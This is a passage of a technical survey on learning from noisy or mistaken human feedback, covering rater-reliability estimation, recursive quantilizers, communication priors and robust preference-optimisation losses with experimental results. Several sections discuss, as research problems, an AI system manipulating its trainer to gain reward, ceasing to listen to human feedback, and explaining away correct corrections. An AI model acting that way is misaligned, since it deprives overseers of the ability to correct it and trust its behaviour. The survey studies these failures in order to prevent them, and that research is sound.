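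A defender of conditioning would include how the news arrived in the evidence, and Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this. His example also shows how Jeffrey's rule can fail. The rule relies on rigidity, which means that new evidence changes the probabilities of the Eᵢ but not what the learner would believe given each of them. Seeing a coin land violates this condition if the learner lists only "at least one head" and "no heads". With feedback, the learner may need to update differently on the same label depending on whether the comparison was sampled at random or picked by someone to make a point.

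### Where the probabilities come from

*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes Jeffrey's wider philosophy, radical probabilism, which denies both that people have an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning and that only new certainties can justify a change of belief. Demski came to a similar view by thinking about mathematical reasoning. Someone might apply a rule of thumb to a large number and conclude that it is very probably prime, even though they have observed nothing new and could not have predicted where their thinking would lead. Demski accepts that such changes need not follow Bayes' rule, but he still requires that a reasoner's beliefs eventually settle and not drift in a direction the reasoner can predict.

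The standard objection to Jeffrey's rule is that its input probabilities need their own justification. The rule specifies how a learner should update its other beliefs after assigning something a new probability of 0.9, but not why 0.9 was the right response. Huttegger calls this black-box learning and points out that it is hard to tell a legitimate shift from an arbitrary one. Superconditioning doesn't solve the problem. It can show that some sets of shifts could not be learning, but the events it invents may be mere mathematical artefacts, so Huttegger treats their existence as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient. Demski replies that ordinary conditioning also takes its observations from outside without justifying them. That seems a fair defence of Jeffrey's framework, but it doesn't help a learner decide whether to believe a particular teacher.

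The objection matters in practice because the benefits of hedged feedback depend on reading its strength correctly. A classical theorem shows that an agent should never expect to lose by waiting for free evidence that it will learn with certainty. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* extends this to virtual evidence, provided that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case. If the learner at 0.2 must choose a reply now, it chooses B and has an 80% chance of being right. If it first consults a teacher who is right 90% of the time whichever reply is better, it follows the teacher and its chance rises to 90%. A teacher who is right 70% of the time would not change its choice, so the learner loses nothing by asking. But the theorem calculates value from the learner's own probabilities. If the 70% teacher claims to be 99% sure and the learner believes it, the learner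 will follow every report and its real chance of being right will fall from 80% to 70%.

Conditioning on the message therefore looks like the safer design for a system that receives feedback as recorded messages. "The teacher reported 0.9" remains true whatever the learner later finds out about the teacher, so the learner can store the report and revise the likelihood ratio attached to it. A system that stores only the updated probability cannot do this. However, the learner needs a model of how teachers arrive at their reports, including when they copy each other, what they believed beforehand and how often they are wrong when they report 99% confidence. If it has to learn that model from more feedback, it faces the regress that Jérémy described.

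## Proposals for learning which feedback is wrong and what it meant

Suppose a rater judges replies well for most of the morning and badly in the hour before lunch. A learner designed for a 10% label error rate can tolerate a few bad labels, and one that accepts hedged labels will give less weight to those the rater felt unsure about. But a hungry rater may feel just as sure, and errors in the same direction build up day after day. The learner has to detect the pattern and discount the labels from that hour, including those it has already learned from. In Demski's other example, someone uses "weird" to mean either "unusual" or "bad". This involves no error, but a learner with only one reading of the word will sometimes misinterpret a sincere remark.

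Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every learning algorithm has a built-in interpretation of its teacher, even if its designers never chose one. A robot that watches its owner eat candy in front of the television might infer that the owner wants damaged teeth, since that is the predictable result. People also don't use praise and blame buttons the way a reward-maximising learner assumes. In one experiment Cederborg describes, an agent moved to a bad spot and then took several good steps back to where it started. People tended to give more praise than blame over the whole loop, so an agent that added up the button presses would learn to repeat it. The Policy Shaping algorithm instead treats each press as a comment on the action just taken. Cederborg reports that it works well with human teachers, although neither model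 fully captured how the teachers in the experiment used the buttons.

### Estimating raters' errors without the right answers

In those examples, a designer has to find the better interpretation. The simplest method for a learner to find out for itself whose feedback is wrong comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer makes mistakes when compiling patient records, even when nobody knows the true entries. Their method alternates between estimating the true entries from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those entries.

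Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each compare the same 100 pairs of replies. All three agree on 60 pairs. Ann disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, Ben on 10 and Cal on 25. For simplicity, assume that each rater is equally accurate whichever reply is better, and that either reply is equally likely to be better. If the learner starts by trusting the majority, Ann appears to be right 95% of the time, Ben 90% and Cal 75%. The odds that each rater's vote is right are therefore 19, 9 and 3 to 1. When Ann disagrees with Ben and Cal, the odds that they are right are 9 × 3/19, or 1.4 to 1, so the majority has only a 59% chance of being right.

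The learner now recalculates each rater's accuracy, counting that 59% as 0.59 of a correct answer for Ben and Cal and 0.41 for Ann. The new figures are 95% for Ann, 89% for Ben and 72% for Cal. After further rounds, they settle at 98%, 86% and 71%.

| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first round | After the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
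| Cal disagrees | 25 | 98% | 99% |
| Ben disagrees | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| Ann disagrees | 5 | 59% | 21% |

The learner ends up accepting Ann's answer even when the other two disagree with her, without any outside information. It can do this because Ann agrees with Ben on 85% of pairs and with Cal on 70%, while Ben and Cal agree on only 65%. If the raters err independently, the one who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate.

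Now suppose that Ann is always right, while Ben and Cal always choose the longer reply, which is the worse one in 30 of the 100 pairs. Ann therefore disagrees with them on those 30 pairs. Starting from the majority again, the learner gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100% and Ann 70%, and further rounds don't change these figures. The model assumes that raters err independently, and two such raters would hardly ever make the same 30 mistakes, so under that assumption Ben and Cal's agreement is strong evidence that they are right. More pairs of the same kind would only raise the probability the learner assigns to Ann being the bad rater. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994), a thesis, examines the effects of such dependent errors in medical testing.

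Even with independent errors, reversing every inferred answer and changing every accuracy a to 1 − a fits the votes equally well. The learner therefore has to assume that raters are mostly right, much as an agent in a corrupt reward decision process has to assume that most of its sources are. The method also needs overlapping work from at least three raters, because two raters give only one rate of agreement, which is not enough to determine two accuracies.

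### Rater reliability in language model training

Several recent models of preference data give each annotator a reliability of their own. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If careful annotators choose reply A with probability p, the share of labels for A is ηp + (1 − η)/2, which is the formula for random flips at a rate of (1 − η)/2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common alternative in which each annotator has a parameter β. In the Bradley-Terry model it multiplies the gap in reward:

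P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

If A leads by two points, an annotator with a β of 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 2 chooses it 98% of the time. Every annotator with a positive β still chooses the better reply more than half the time, so if most annotators favour a long but worse reply, the model can fit their choices only by giving that reply the higher score.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to DPO. For each annotator, it estimates how likely that person is to say "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer. This can capture habits such as calling a tie to avoid committing. It then trains on the inferred true answers, dropping the inferred ties and giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

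They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6% against an older GPT-4 model, and the new method raised this to 38.3%. Using the inferred labels without the weights gave 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the labels. Dropping the comparisons that annotators had felt least sure about gave only 36.1%. But on a harder benchmark, the new method lowered the score of a Qwen model trained with DPO from 78.2% to 77.1%.

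The win rates do not show whether the reliability scores were right. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low scores had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The method also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so part of the benefit may come from discarding contested comparisons, where unusual tastes would be most visible. Their second dataset did not identify its annotators, so they treated the first label on every comparison as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. The method needs several labels for each comparison, which few public datasets have.

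All these models also assume there is a true preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that this assumption holds to varying degrees, and that some labels come from people who had no preference about the replies until they were asked to choose. An accuracy score for such a label has no clear meaning.

### Raters whose judgement varies

A single reliability score for each person cannot represent someone whose reliability changes during the day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators' preferences may shift under sustained stress or distressing material, and that a reward model would learn the average over these states. Hunger would have the same effect. Suppose rested raters judge as if a cautious reply scored one point higher than the alternative, and hungry raters as if it scored one point lower.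 Rested raters then choose the cautious reply 73% of the time and hungry raters 27%. If hungry raters supply 30% of the labels, the cautious reply is chosen 59% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it only 0.37 points higher. If they supply 60%, the model scores it below the alternative.

Hiring more raters leaves these figures unchanged if the new raters keep the same hours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the bias can survive averaging even when raters' states are independent, if those states are persistently shifted in one direction. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but have no data yet. Preference datasets often include the time of each label but rarely record workload or breaks. With times alone, a learner could fit one reward function to the morning's labels and another to those from before lunch. It could establish that the two functions differ, but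 the labels would not show which to trust.

Other feedback is wrong because the rater is mistaken about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand was only in front of the ball, but some evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A standard learner would learn from this that people like a hand in front of a ball. A learner that also had information about what the evaluators believed could instead learn that they were rewarding the grasp.

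Lang and Forré assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, such as "ball grasped" and "table damaged", each multiplied by how much the person likes it. Their feedback is the same sum over the features they believe are present. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points when they believe that the hand grasped the ball and damaged nothing, and 2 points when they believe that it grasped the ball and damaged the table. Grasping is then worth 5 and damage −3, so a hand that missed the ball and damaged the table should score −3, whatever score it received. But if the camera never shows the table, the evaluator never reports on damage, and the value of damage remains unknown. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all their observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur.

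The difficulty is that the learner needs to know the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a richer belief model that can represent every set of values and feedback compatible with the true one. They suggest building it from a large pretrained AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing the suggestion to others.

### Recursive quantilizers

Each of these methods revises one aspect of the feedback and fixes the rest in advance. Demski wanted a learner that could revise all of it. In *Learning Normativity*, he describes the obstacle as a series of retreats. Designers can have a machine learn human values instead of specifying them, but they must then specify how it learns. They could have a machine learn that too, and so on. Each retreat gains something but leaves a new specification to write. His recursive quantilizers try to collapse all these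 levels into one.

Quantilisation, the random choice among good options described earlier, needs a value function to rank the options and a safe distribution to draw them from. In Demski's first version, each option is a package containing an answer for the user, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for how hard to optimise. The system draws three packages at random, takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the optimisation setting from the third, and uses them to select a new package. It repeats this until the mix of packages stops changing. People can give feedback on the answers, on the value functions, or on how packages evaluate one another.

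Demski himself says this design addresses "no perfect feedback" at most indirectly. It also cannot reinterpret earlier feedback, because a fixed rule turns each piece of feedback into a permanent change in the probabilities of the packages. If the system later learned that a rater had been unreliable before lunch, it could not redo the changes caused by the rater's labels from that time.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski's follow-up, uses people's own scoring rule only in the first round, where it might simply count explicit ratings. Later rounds use rules proposed by the systems selected so far, and these rules can reinterpret the whole record. The first round would treat the hungry rater's labels as correct, but a later one could take into account a comment in which the rater apologised for them. Demski wanted to reconcile two conflicting aims. "Robust listening" means that the system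 never reaches a point where it ignores people entirely, and "arbitrary reinterpretation" means that it can completely change its view of what they meant. He argues that the ideal version achieves both, because a literal reading of the feedback always determines where the process starts.

The ideal version has unlimited computing power and receives all the feedback at the outset. In practice people would add feedback as they watched the system train, and Demski concedes that a partly trained system could "easily stop listening to human feedback on important matters" if it was sure the humans were mistaken. Running the system repeatedly also adds risk. If one draw in 10,000 from the safe distribution is catastrophic and the system chooses among the best 1% of draws, the risk in a single round can reach 1%. Over a hundred independent rounds at that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe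 would be 63%. Later rounds might be much safer if the systems became better at recognising catastrophes, but Demski had no argument that they would improve fast enough. He ended the post suspecting that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

### Feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested a different approach in the discussion of Demski's essay and developed it in *communication prior as alignment strategy*. The learner assumes from the start that the person is trying to tell it something. Wentworth illustrates this with Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words on the table. The clue "blue" could mean "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water". A player who meant the second pair would probably have said "weather", so the partner should guess the first.

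Let X be the intended meaning and M the message. The learner starts with P₀(X|M), a reading based only on the literal content, and then takes into account that the sender chose M to get X across:

P₁(X|M) ∝ P(M is the sender's best message | X) × P₀(X|M)

The best message is the one that gives X the highest probability under P₀, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Taken literally, "blue" leaves the two pairs at 50% each, while "weather" points only to "sky" and "water". A perfect player would therefore never say "blue" for "sky" and "water", so P₁ gives the other pair 100%. The sender may have anticipated this reasoning, so the learner can repeat the step, this time defining the best message as the one that gives X the highest probability under P₁. The learner still multiplies by P₀, because multiplying by P₁ would count the sender's choice twice. Similarly, if a reviewer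 could have written "unusual" but chose "weird", the choice suggests disapproval.

Real people do not plan their words so carefully, and Wentworth says the learner would need a rough model of how they choose them. If only 70% of players with the second pair would say "weather" and the rest would say "blue", then "blue" points to the first pair with a probability of 1/1.3, or 77%. Wentworth also imagines a system that treats its own source code as a message from its programmers, and so might recognise a bug as something they did not mean. If its first model of people was close enough to the truth, the system could correct the remaining errors. He adds that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems" of alignment, because someone still has to supply that first model and a way of identifying human values.

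Demski agreed that a learner must recognise communication as communication, which his own design did not do. But he objected that starting there permanently limits the system to one particular model of communication. In the Codenames example, the answer of 77% depends on the 70%, so a learner that could not question the 70% would repeat any error in it. Wentworth largely accepted this, writing that his strategy relies on the system outgrowing its first model of communication and that "we have essentially no theory to back that up".

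### Complete feedback

In 2024 Demski proposed a condition called complete feedback, under which the trainer can give feedback on any part of the system, including the hypotheses it uses to explain earlier feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not meet this condition. A system may form the hypothesis that whatever the trainer rewards is good. This hypothesis fits every reward, including rewards obtained by deceiving the trainer, so no further reward can be evidence against it. Demski had already suggested in the discussion of *Learning Normativity* that people could give feedback directly against this hypothesis and in favour of hypotheses in which manipulation corrupts their feedback.

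Demski states the proposal in terms of logical induction, a theory in which many "traders" bet on statements and the market prices serve as the system's beliefs. The trainer can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels another's bets. The system accepts all past feedback, but the trainer should teach it to distrust feedback it expects to get by manipulating people. Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because the trainer still has to find and reject the manipulative hypotheses.

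Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, whereas the willingness to accept correction concerns desires. A trainer who can make a system believe that the sky is green has not made it want to be corrected. Demski replied that the framework can also represent desires, and that beliefs and desires are hard to keep separate. A rich enough set of hypotheses will include some that use predictions to influence the world, for instance by making forecasts that come true because people act on them, and training for accuracy alone does not rule these out. Byrnes answered that a capable system might not need such a rich set, because its predictive part could be as limited as a network of probabilities.

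Byrnes's more serious objection is that if training constantly pushes one part of a system towards accurate prediction, and the trainer edits that part to be less accurate, further training may find a way around the edit. He did not object to feedback that only chooses between self-fulfilling predictions, because training for accuracy would not favour any of them. The objection seems to limit complete feedback considerably. The hypothesis that the trainer rewards whatever looks good may be accurate, and the system may need it to predict the trainer even when it should not adopt it as a goal.

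### What behaviour cannot reveal

Choosing whether to trust the labels from the morning or those from before lunch is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour does not determine both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Someone who always chooses A over B may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and always choose badly, or have no preference and choose A from habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every situation anyone could observe.

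Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true explanation from others that would lead a learner to act very badly. They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions that it cannot derive from observation alone, such as the assumption that people judge better when they are not hungry. Lang and Forré avoid this problem only by assuming that the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, and Dawid and Skene only by assuming that raters err independently and are mostly right.

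Armstrong would give the learner the right assumptions at the start. Demski thinks this leads back to his series of retreats, since the system would have to learn those assumptions from people and someone would have to specify how. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he argued that any fixed rule for interpreting feedback would eventually cause trouble as systems became more powerful. The β model, for example, implies that the best option is always the one people choose most often, which is false wherever mistakes are more common than correct answers. A commenter replied that a system trained with a crude rule may still acquire a subtler understanding of people, as a language model might when it learns to interpret instructions sensibly. The commenter accepted that a fixed rule would fail for a sufficiently powerful system, but expected developers to replace it before then.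 This plan seems workable as long as developers can tell when the rule has begun to fail.

### Explaining away a correct correction

A learner that can judge its teacher unreliable can also do so wrongly. Suppose it is 99% sure that users prefer long answers, and a teacher tells it that they prefer short ones. The learner thinks there is an 80% chance that the teacher is always right about this and a 20% chance that the teacher is biased and would say "short" whatever users prefer. If users do prefer short answers, the teacher was certain to say so. If they prefer long ones, there was a 20% chance that the teacher would say "short", because only a biased teacher would. The correction is therefore five times as likely if users prefer short answers, and the learner's confidence that they prefer long ones falls only from 99% to 95%.

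If the teacher repeats the correction a thousand times, the learner's confidence stays at 95%, because a biased teacher would have repeated it as well. The learner is now 96% sure that the teacher is biased. If the teacher was right, the learner has followed Bayes' rule at every step and still rejected correct feedback. A learner that assumed a fixed 5% error rate for the teacher would have accepted the correction after hearing it twice, but it would accept a biased teacher's correction just as quickly.

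Separate evidence about the teacher can resolve the deadlock, such as a question on which the correct answer is long and the teacher says so. Without such evidence, the order of the feedback matters a great deal. The same commenter pointed out that the first few pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets everything after them, so an early mistake could lock in a policy of ignoring people. For the early stages, Demski suggests restarting training from scratch whenever people add important feedback, so that the system doesn't interpret the new feedback using beliefs it has already formed about its teachers.

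## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a method has caught errors or thrown out correct feedback. To make this easier to check, researchers add errors themselves. They reverse a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, usually 10% to 40%, then train one model in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to withstand errors. They compare the models on examples kept out of training. Because they know which labels they reversed, they can also count how many a method finds.

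Researchers usually evaluate language models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply. The judge is nearly always another AI model. The reference replies differ between studies, so a win rate of 80% in one study may be no better than 60% in another. Win rates are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods within the same study.

### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

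Ordinary training can withstand many randomly flipped labels if the preference is easy to recognise. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that a model should learn to endorse or reject, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set of statements concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and another a willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). With DPO and two related losses, accuracy on new statements about trades held up until the flip rate was fairly high. Accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance (50%) as the flip rate rose.

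Im and Li trace the difference to the model's internal representations. They measured the distance between the average representations of the statements to endorse and the statements to reject, which was 18.3 for trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions separated both sets more widely and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller model did worse on both counts. They also prove, under assumptions about how the representations are distributed, that with a flip rate of ρ, the number of comparisons needed for poorly separated data grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², the same rate as in Angluin and Laird's customs example.

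These datasets make it easier to learn from partly reversed labels, because every statement in a set tests the same trait and the correct labels can outweigh the reversed ones. In a general preference dataset, each prompt may raise a question that few other prompts address, so there may be few correct labels to offset a reversed one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used more varied prompts and far more data. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, had each one select the reply it scored highest from up to 8,192 replies to a new prompt, and then scored that reply with the 70-billion-parameter model. The best score they could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons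 used in training. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

In a second version of the experiment, they drew each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same curve still fitted well, explaining 95% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 99% without noise.

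The fit doesn't show that a third of all labels can be wrong with little loss of reward, because it describes only the shape of the curve, not its height. The errors were also of the mildest kind, since they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where the Bradley-Terry loss already allows for them.

### R3M: a correction for each comparison

Robust methods aim to do better than ordinary training when errors do not follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed one called R3M, which gives every comparison its own correction term δ:

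P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l) + δ)

As before, w is the reply the annotator chose and l is the one the annotator rejected. A large δ can account for a strange label without any change to the reward scores. If every record could have a large δ for free, the reward model would learn nothing, so R3M charges for it:

Loss on one record = −log σ(r(w) − r(l) + δ) + λ|δ|

The penalty λ lies between 0 and 1. Training alternates between two steps. First it holds the reward model fixed and computes the best correction for each record, which has an exact formula:

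δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − [r(w) − r(l)])

The method then holds the corrections δ fixed and adjusts the reward model slightly. With λ = 0.5, the term log(1/λ − 1) is zero, so a record needs no correction if the model scores the chosen reply at least as high as the other. If the chosen reply trails by four points, δ becomes 4 to make up the difference. With λ = 0.9, a record gets a correction only when the chosen reply trails by more than 2.2 points. Records whose δ stays above zero are the suspected outliers.

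R3M keeps corrected records in training but limits how much a wrong label can influence the reward model. By the formula above, a record with a positive δ influences the model with strength λ, however badly it fits. In ordinary training, that strength would approach 1 as the fit worsened.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times (4s + C₀k)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of outliers, k is the number of prompt-reply combinations and C₀ is another constant. This bound can shrink to zero only if outliers grow more slowly than the data, as when 100 outliers among 10,000 comparisons become 1,000 among a million. If 2% of labels are always bad, the bound levels off above zero. The guarantee therefore suits something like a corruption budget, which limits the total number of bad labels, rather than contamination,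 which corrupts a fixed share of them.

The theorem also does not show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty at 1/n in a loss that averages over n records, so raising a record's δ by one adds one to that record's loss. The same increase always lowers the logarithmic part of the loss by less than one, so every correction stays at zero and R3M becomes ordinary training. The bound therefore holds equally for ordinary training, and the evidence for R3M comes from its experiments.

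The most informative of these used simulated robots, because the simulator supplies the true reward. Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from it, corrupted them in three ways, and scored each trained robot so that 1 means as good as training on the true reward. In one test they reversed the labels of the most clear-cut pairs in each batch:

| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R3M |
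|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

R3M usually scored higher, but both methods failed when the clearest quarter of the labels were lost. R3M helped more when the errors were mainly in comparisons between options of similar quality. At the noisiest setting, it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.89 for HalfCheetah and from 0.53 to 0.66 for Ant. For a third robot, Hopper, the spread across the ten runs was often larger than the gain.

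In their language-model experiments, Bukharin and colleagues mainly left the preference labels unaltered. They trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF and on comparisons of summaries, then had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its replies to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. Adding R3M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Chance can move a win rate on 800 prompts by a couple of points, so these gains are suggestive at best. Discarding suspicious pairs and training again, which took twice as much training, did slightly better than R3M on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue. Bukharin and colleagues also reversed randomly chosen labels in both datasets, and R3M outperformed DPO at each rate they tried.

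### Letting the pull of an extreme label fade

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, consider a cap on the influence of a wrong label too weak. They want that influence to fall towards zero as the label becomes more extreme, a property statisticians call redescending. They prove that DPO, conservative DPO and the corrected loss for a known flip rate all lack this property.

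Their own method, Hölder-DPO, has this property. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label, so p = σ(h), where h is the lead of the chosen reply in implicit reward. DPO minimises −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hölder-DPO replaces it with a loss that levels off:

Loss on one record = γp^(1 + γ) − (1 + γ)p^γ

The setting γ is a positive number. Its default value of 2 makes the loss 2p³ − 3p², which is flat at p = 0, so a label that the model considers nearly impossible has almost no effect on the model.

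Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, started from a different requirement and arrived at something similar. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) is always the same constant K. Suppose each label flips with probability ρ. The expected loss is then:

(1 − ρ)ℓ(h) + ρℓ(−h) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(h) + ρK

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but the same model still minimises it, so developers don't need to know ρ as long as it is below one half. Angluin and Laird's rule of choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements works for the same reason. The sigmoid loss, which is 1 − p, did best for Nishimori and colleagues.

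The two proposals are closer than their theories suggest. With γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO losses for a label and for its reverse always add up to −1, so Hölder-DPO in its default form is itself a symmetric loss. The table compares how strongly one record pulls on the model under each method:

| Lead of the chosen reply | DPO | R3M, λ = 0.5 | Sigmoid loss | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
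| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Under DPO, the labels that clash most with the model pull hardest. Under the two symmetric losses, the undecided pairs do.

This protection has a drawback for value learning, because the fading does not depend on whether the label is wrong. When an annotator corrects a firmly mistaken model, the correction has about one five-hundredth of the pull under Hölder-DPO that it has under DPO. The learner in the previous section dismissed a thousand corrections because of how it reasoned about its teacher, and here the shape of the loss can have the same effect. Every lead is zero when training starts, so all labels count equally at first. Labels fade later if they conflict with what the model learned early on from the rest of the data. A correct label on an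 unusual subject could fade this way if the labels around it are misleading.

Symmetric losses also discard information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Nishimori and colleagues show that these losses recover the order of the replies but not the size of the gaps between their scores. If a model can fit a pair freely, it will widen the gap without limit whether 60% or 95% of people prefer the winner.

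### Using the loss to find mislabelled pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the model trained with Hölder-DPO to search for wrong labels. They estimate the share of labels that are wrong, rank all records by p, and flag that share from the bottom of the list.

To get the estimate, they assume that the model has in effect fitted only the clean part of the data, and they calculate what share of the whole dataset this part makes up. With γ = 2, their formula simplifies to:

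Estimated share of wrong labels = 1 − mean(p) × mean(p²)/mean(p³)

Suppose 80 of 100 records have p = 0.9 and the other 20 are reversed and have p close to zero. The formula correctly gives 20%. If the reversed records instead have p = 0.3, it gives only 12%. If no label is wrong but 20 pairs are near ties with p = 0.5, it gives 6%. The formula measures how unevenly p is spread over the records, which matches the error rate only if the model assigns wrong labels a probability near zero and right ones about equal probabilities. Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly assume roughly the first of these conditions.

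They tested the method on continuations of film reviews written by GPT2-large, with a sentiment classifier as the source of truth. They dropped close pairs, kept 10,000 clear ones for training, and reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward throughout. Its estimates of the flip rate were accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that. When the true rate was 40%, the result depended on γ:

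| γ | Estimated share of wrong labels | Flagged labels that were really reversed | Reversed labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. At the default setting, the method was usually right when it flagged a label, but it missed nearly half of the errors.

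Detection was almost perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF with 42,500 training records. This test may be easier than it looks because GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies, so a model could identify a reversed pair from GPT-4's style in the reply marked as worse.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to real data without adding any flips. Using Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original HH-RLHF were wrong, the highest figure among three datasets. When they removed the flagged pairs and trained again, the win rate improved for every training method they tried. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

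The improvement is good evidence that the flagged pairs were unhelpful, but weaker evidence that they were mislabelled. Fujisawa and colleagues checked pairs by hand and found that many came from harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, where both replies supplied the information. An annotator who has to choose between two bad replies may choose either without making a mistake. The 25% figure is also uncertain, because the same setting reported 24% on the film reviews when the true figure was 40%. R3M gave a positive correction to only 1.2% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. The two methods define an outlier differently, and each has a setting that changes the count, so neither figure measures the error rate.

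### How large the gains are

Most of the language model studies find that random flips lower the win rate of plain DPO by less than one might expect. When Nishimori and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a sample of HH-RLHF, the win rate of DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6%. The table shows how much the robust methods gained over DPO at that flip rate:

| Study | Model | Dataset | Judge | DPO | Robust method |
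|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | HH-RLHF | GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% | 82.1% (sigmoid loss) |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 60.7% (sigmoid loss) |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Ministral-8B | OASST1 | GPT-4 | 58.0% | 63.1% (Hölder-DPO) |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | NeMo-12B | OASST1 | GPT-4 | 60.2% | 64.7% (Hölder-DPO) |

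UltraFeedback and OASST1 are two other public preference datasets. The gains range from about 2.5 to 5 points, but not all of this comes from resistance to flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points before Nishimori and colleagues flipped any labels, and by 5.2 points when they flipped 40%. On HH-RLHF, the lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. The lead without added flips could mean that the original labels contain errors, or that the sigmoid loss suits these models for some unrelated reason.

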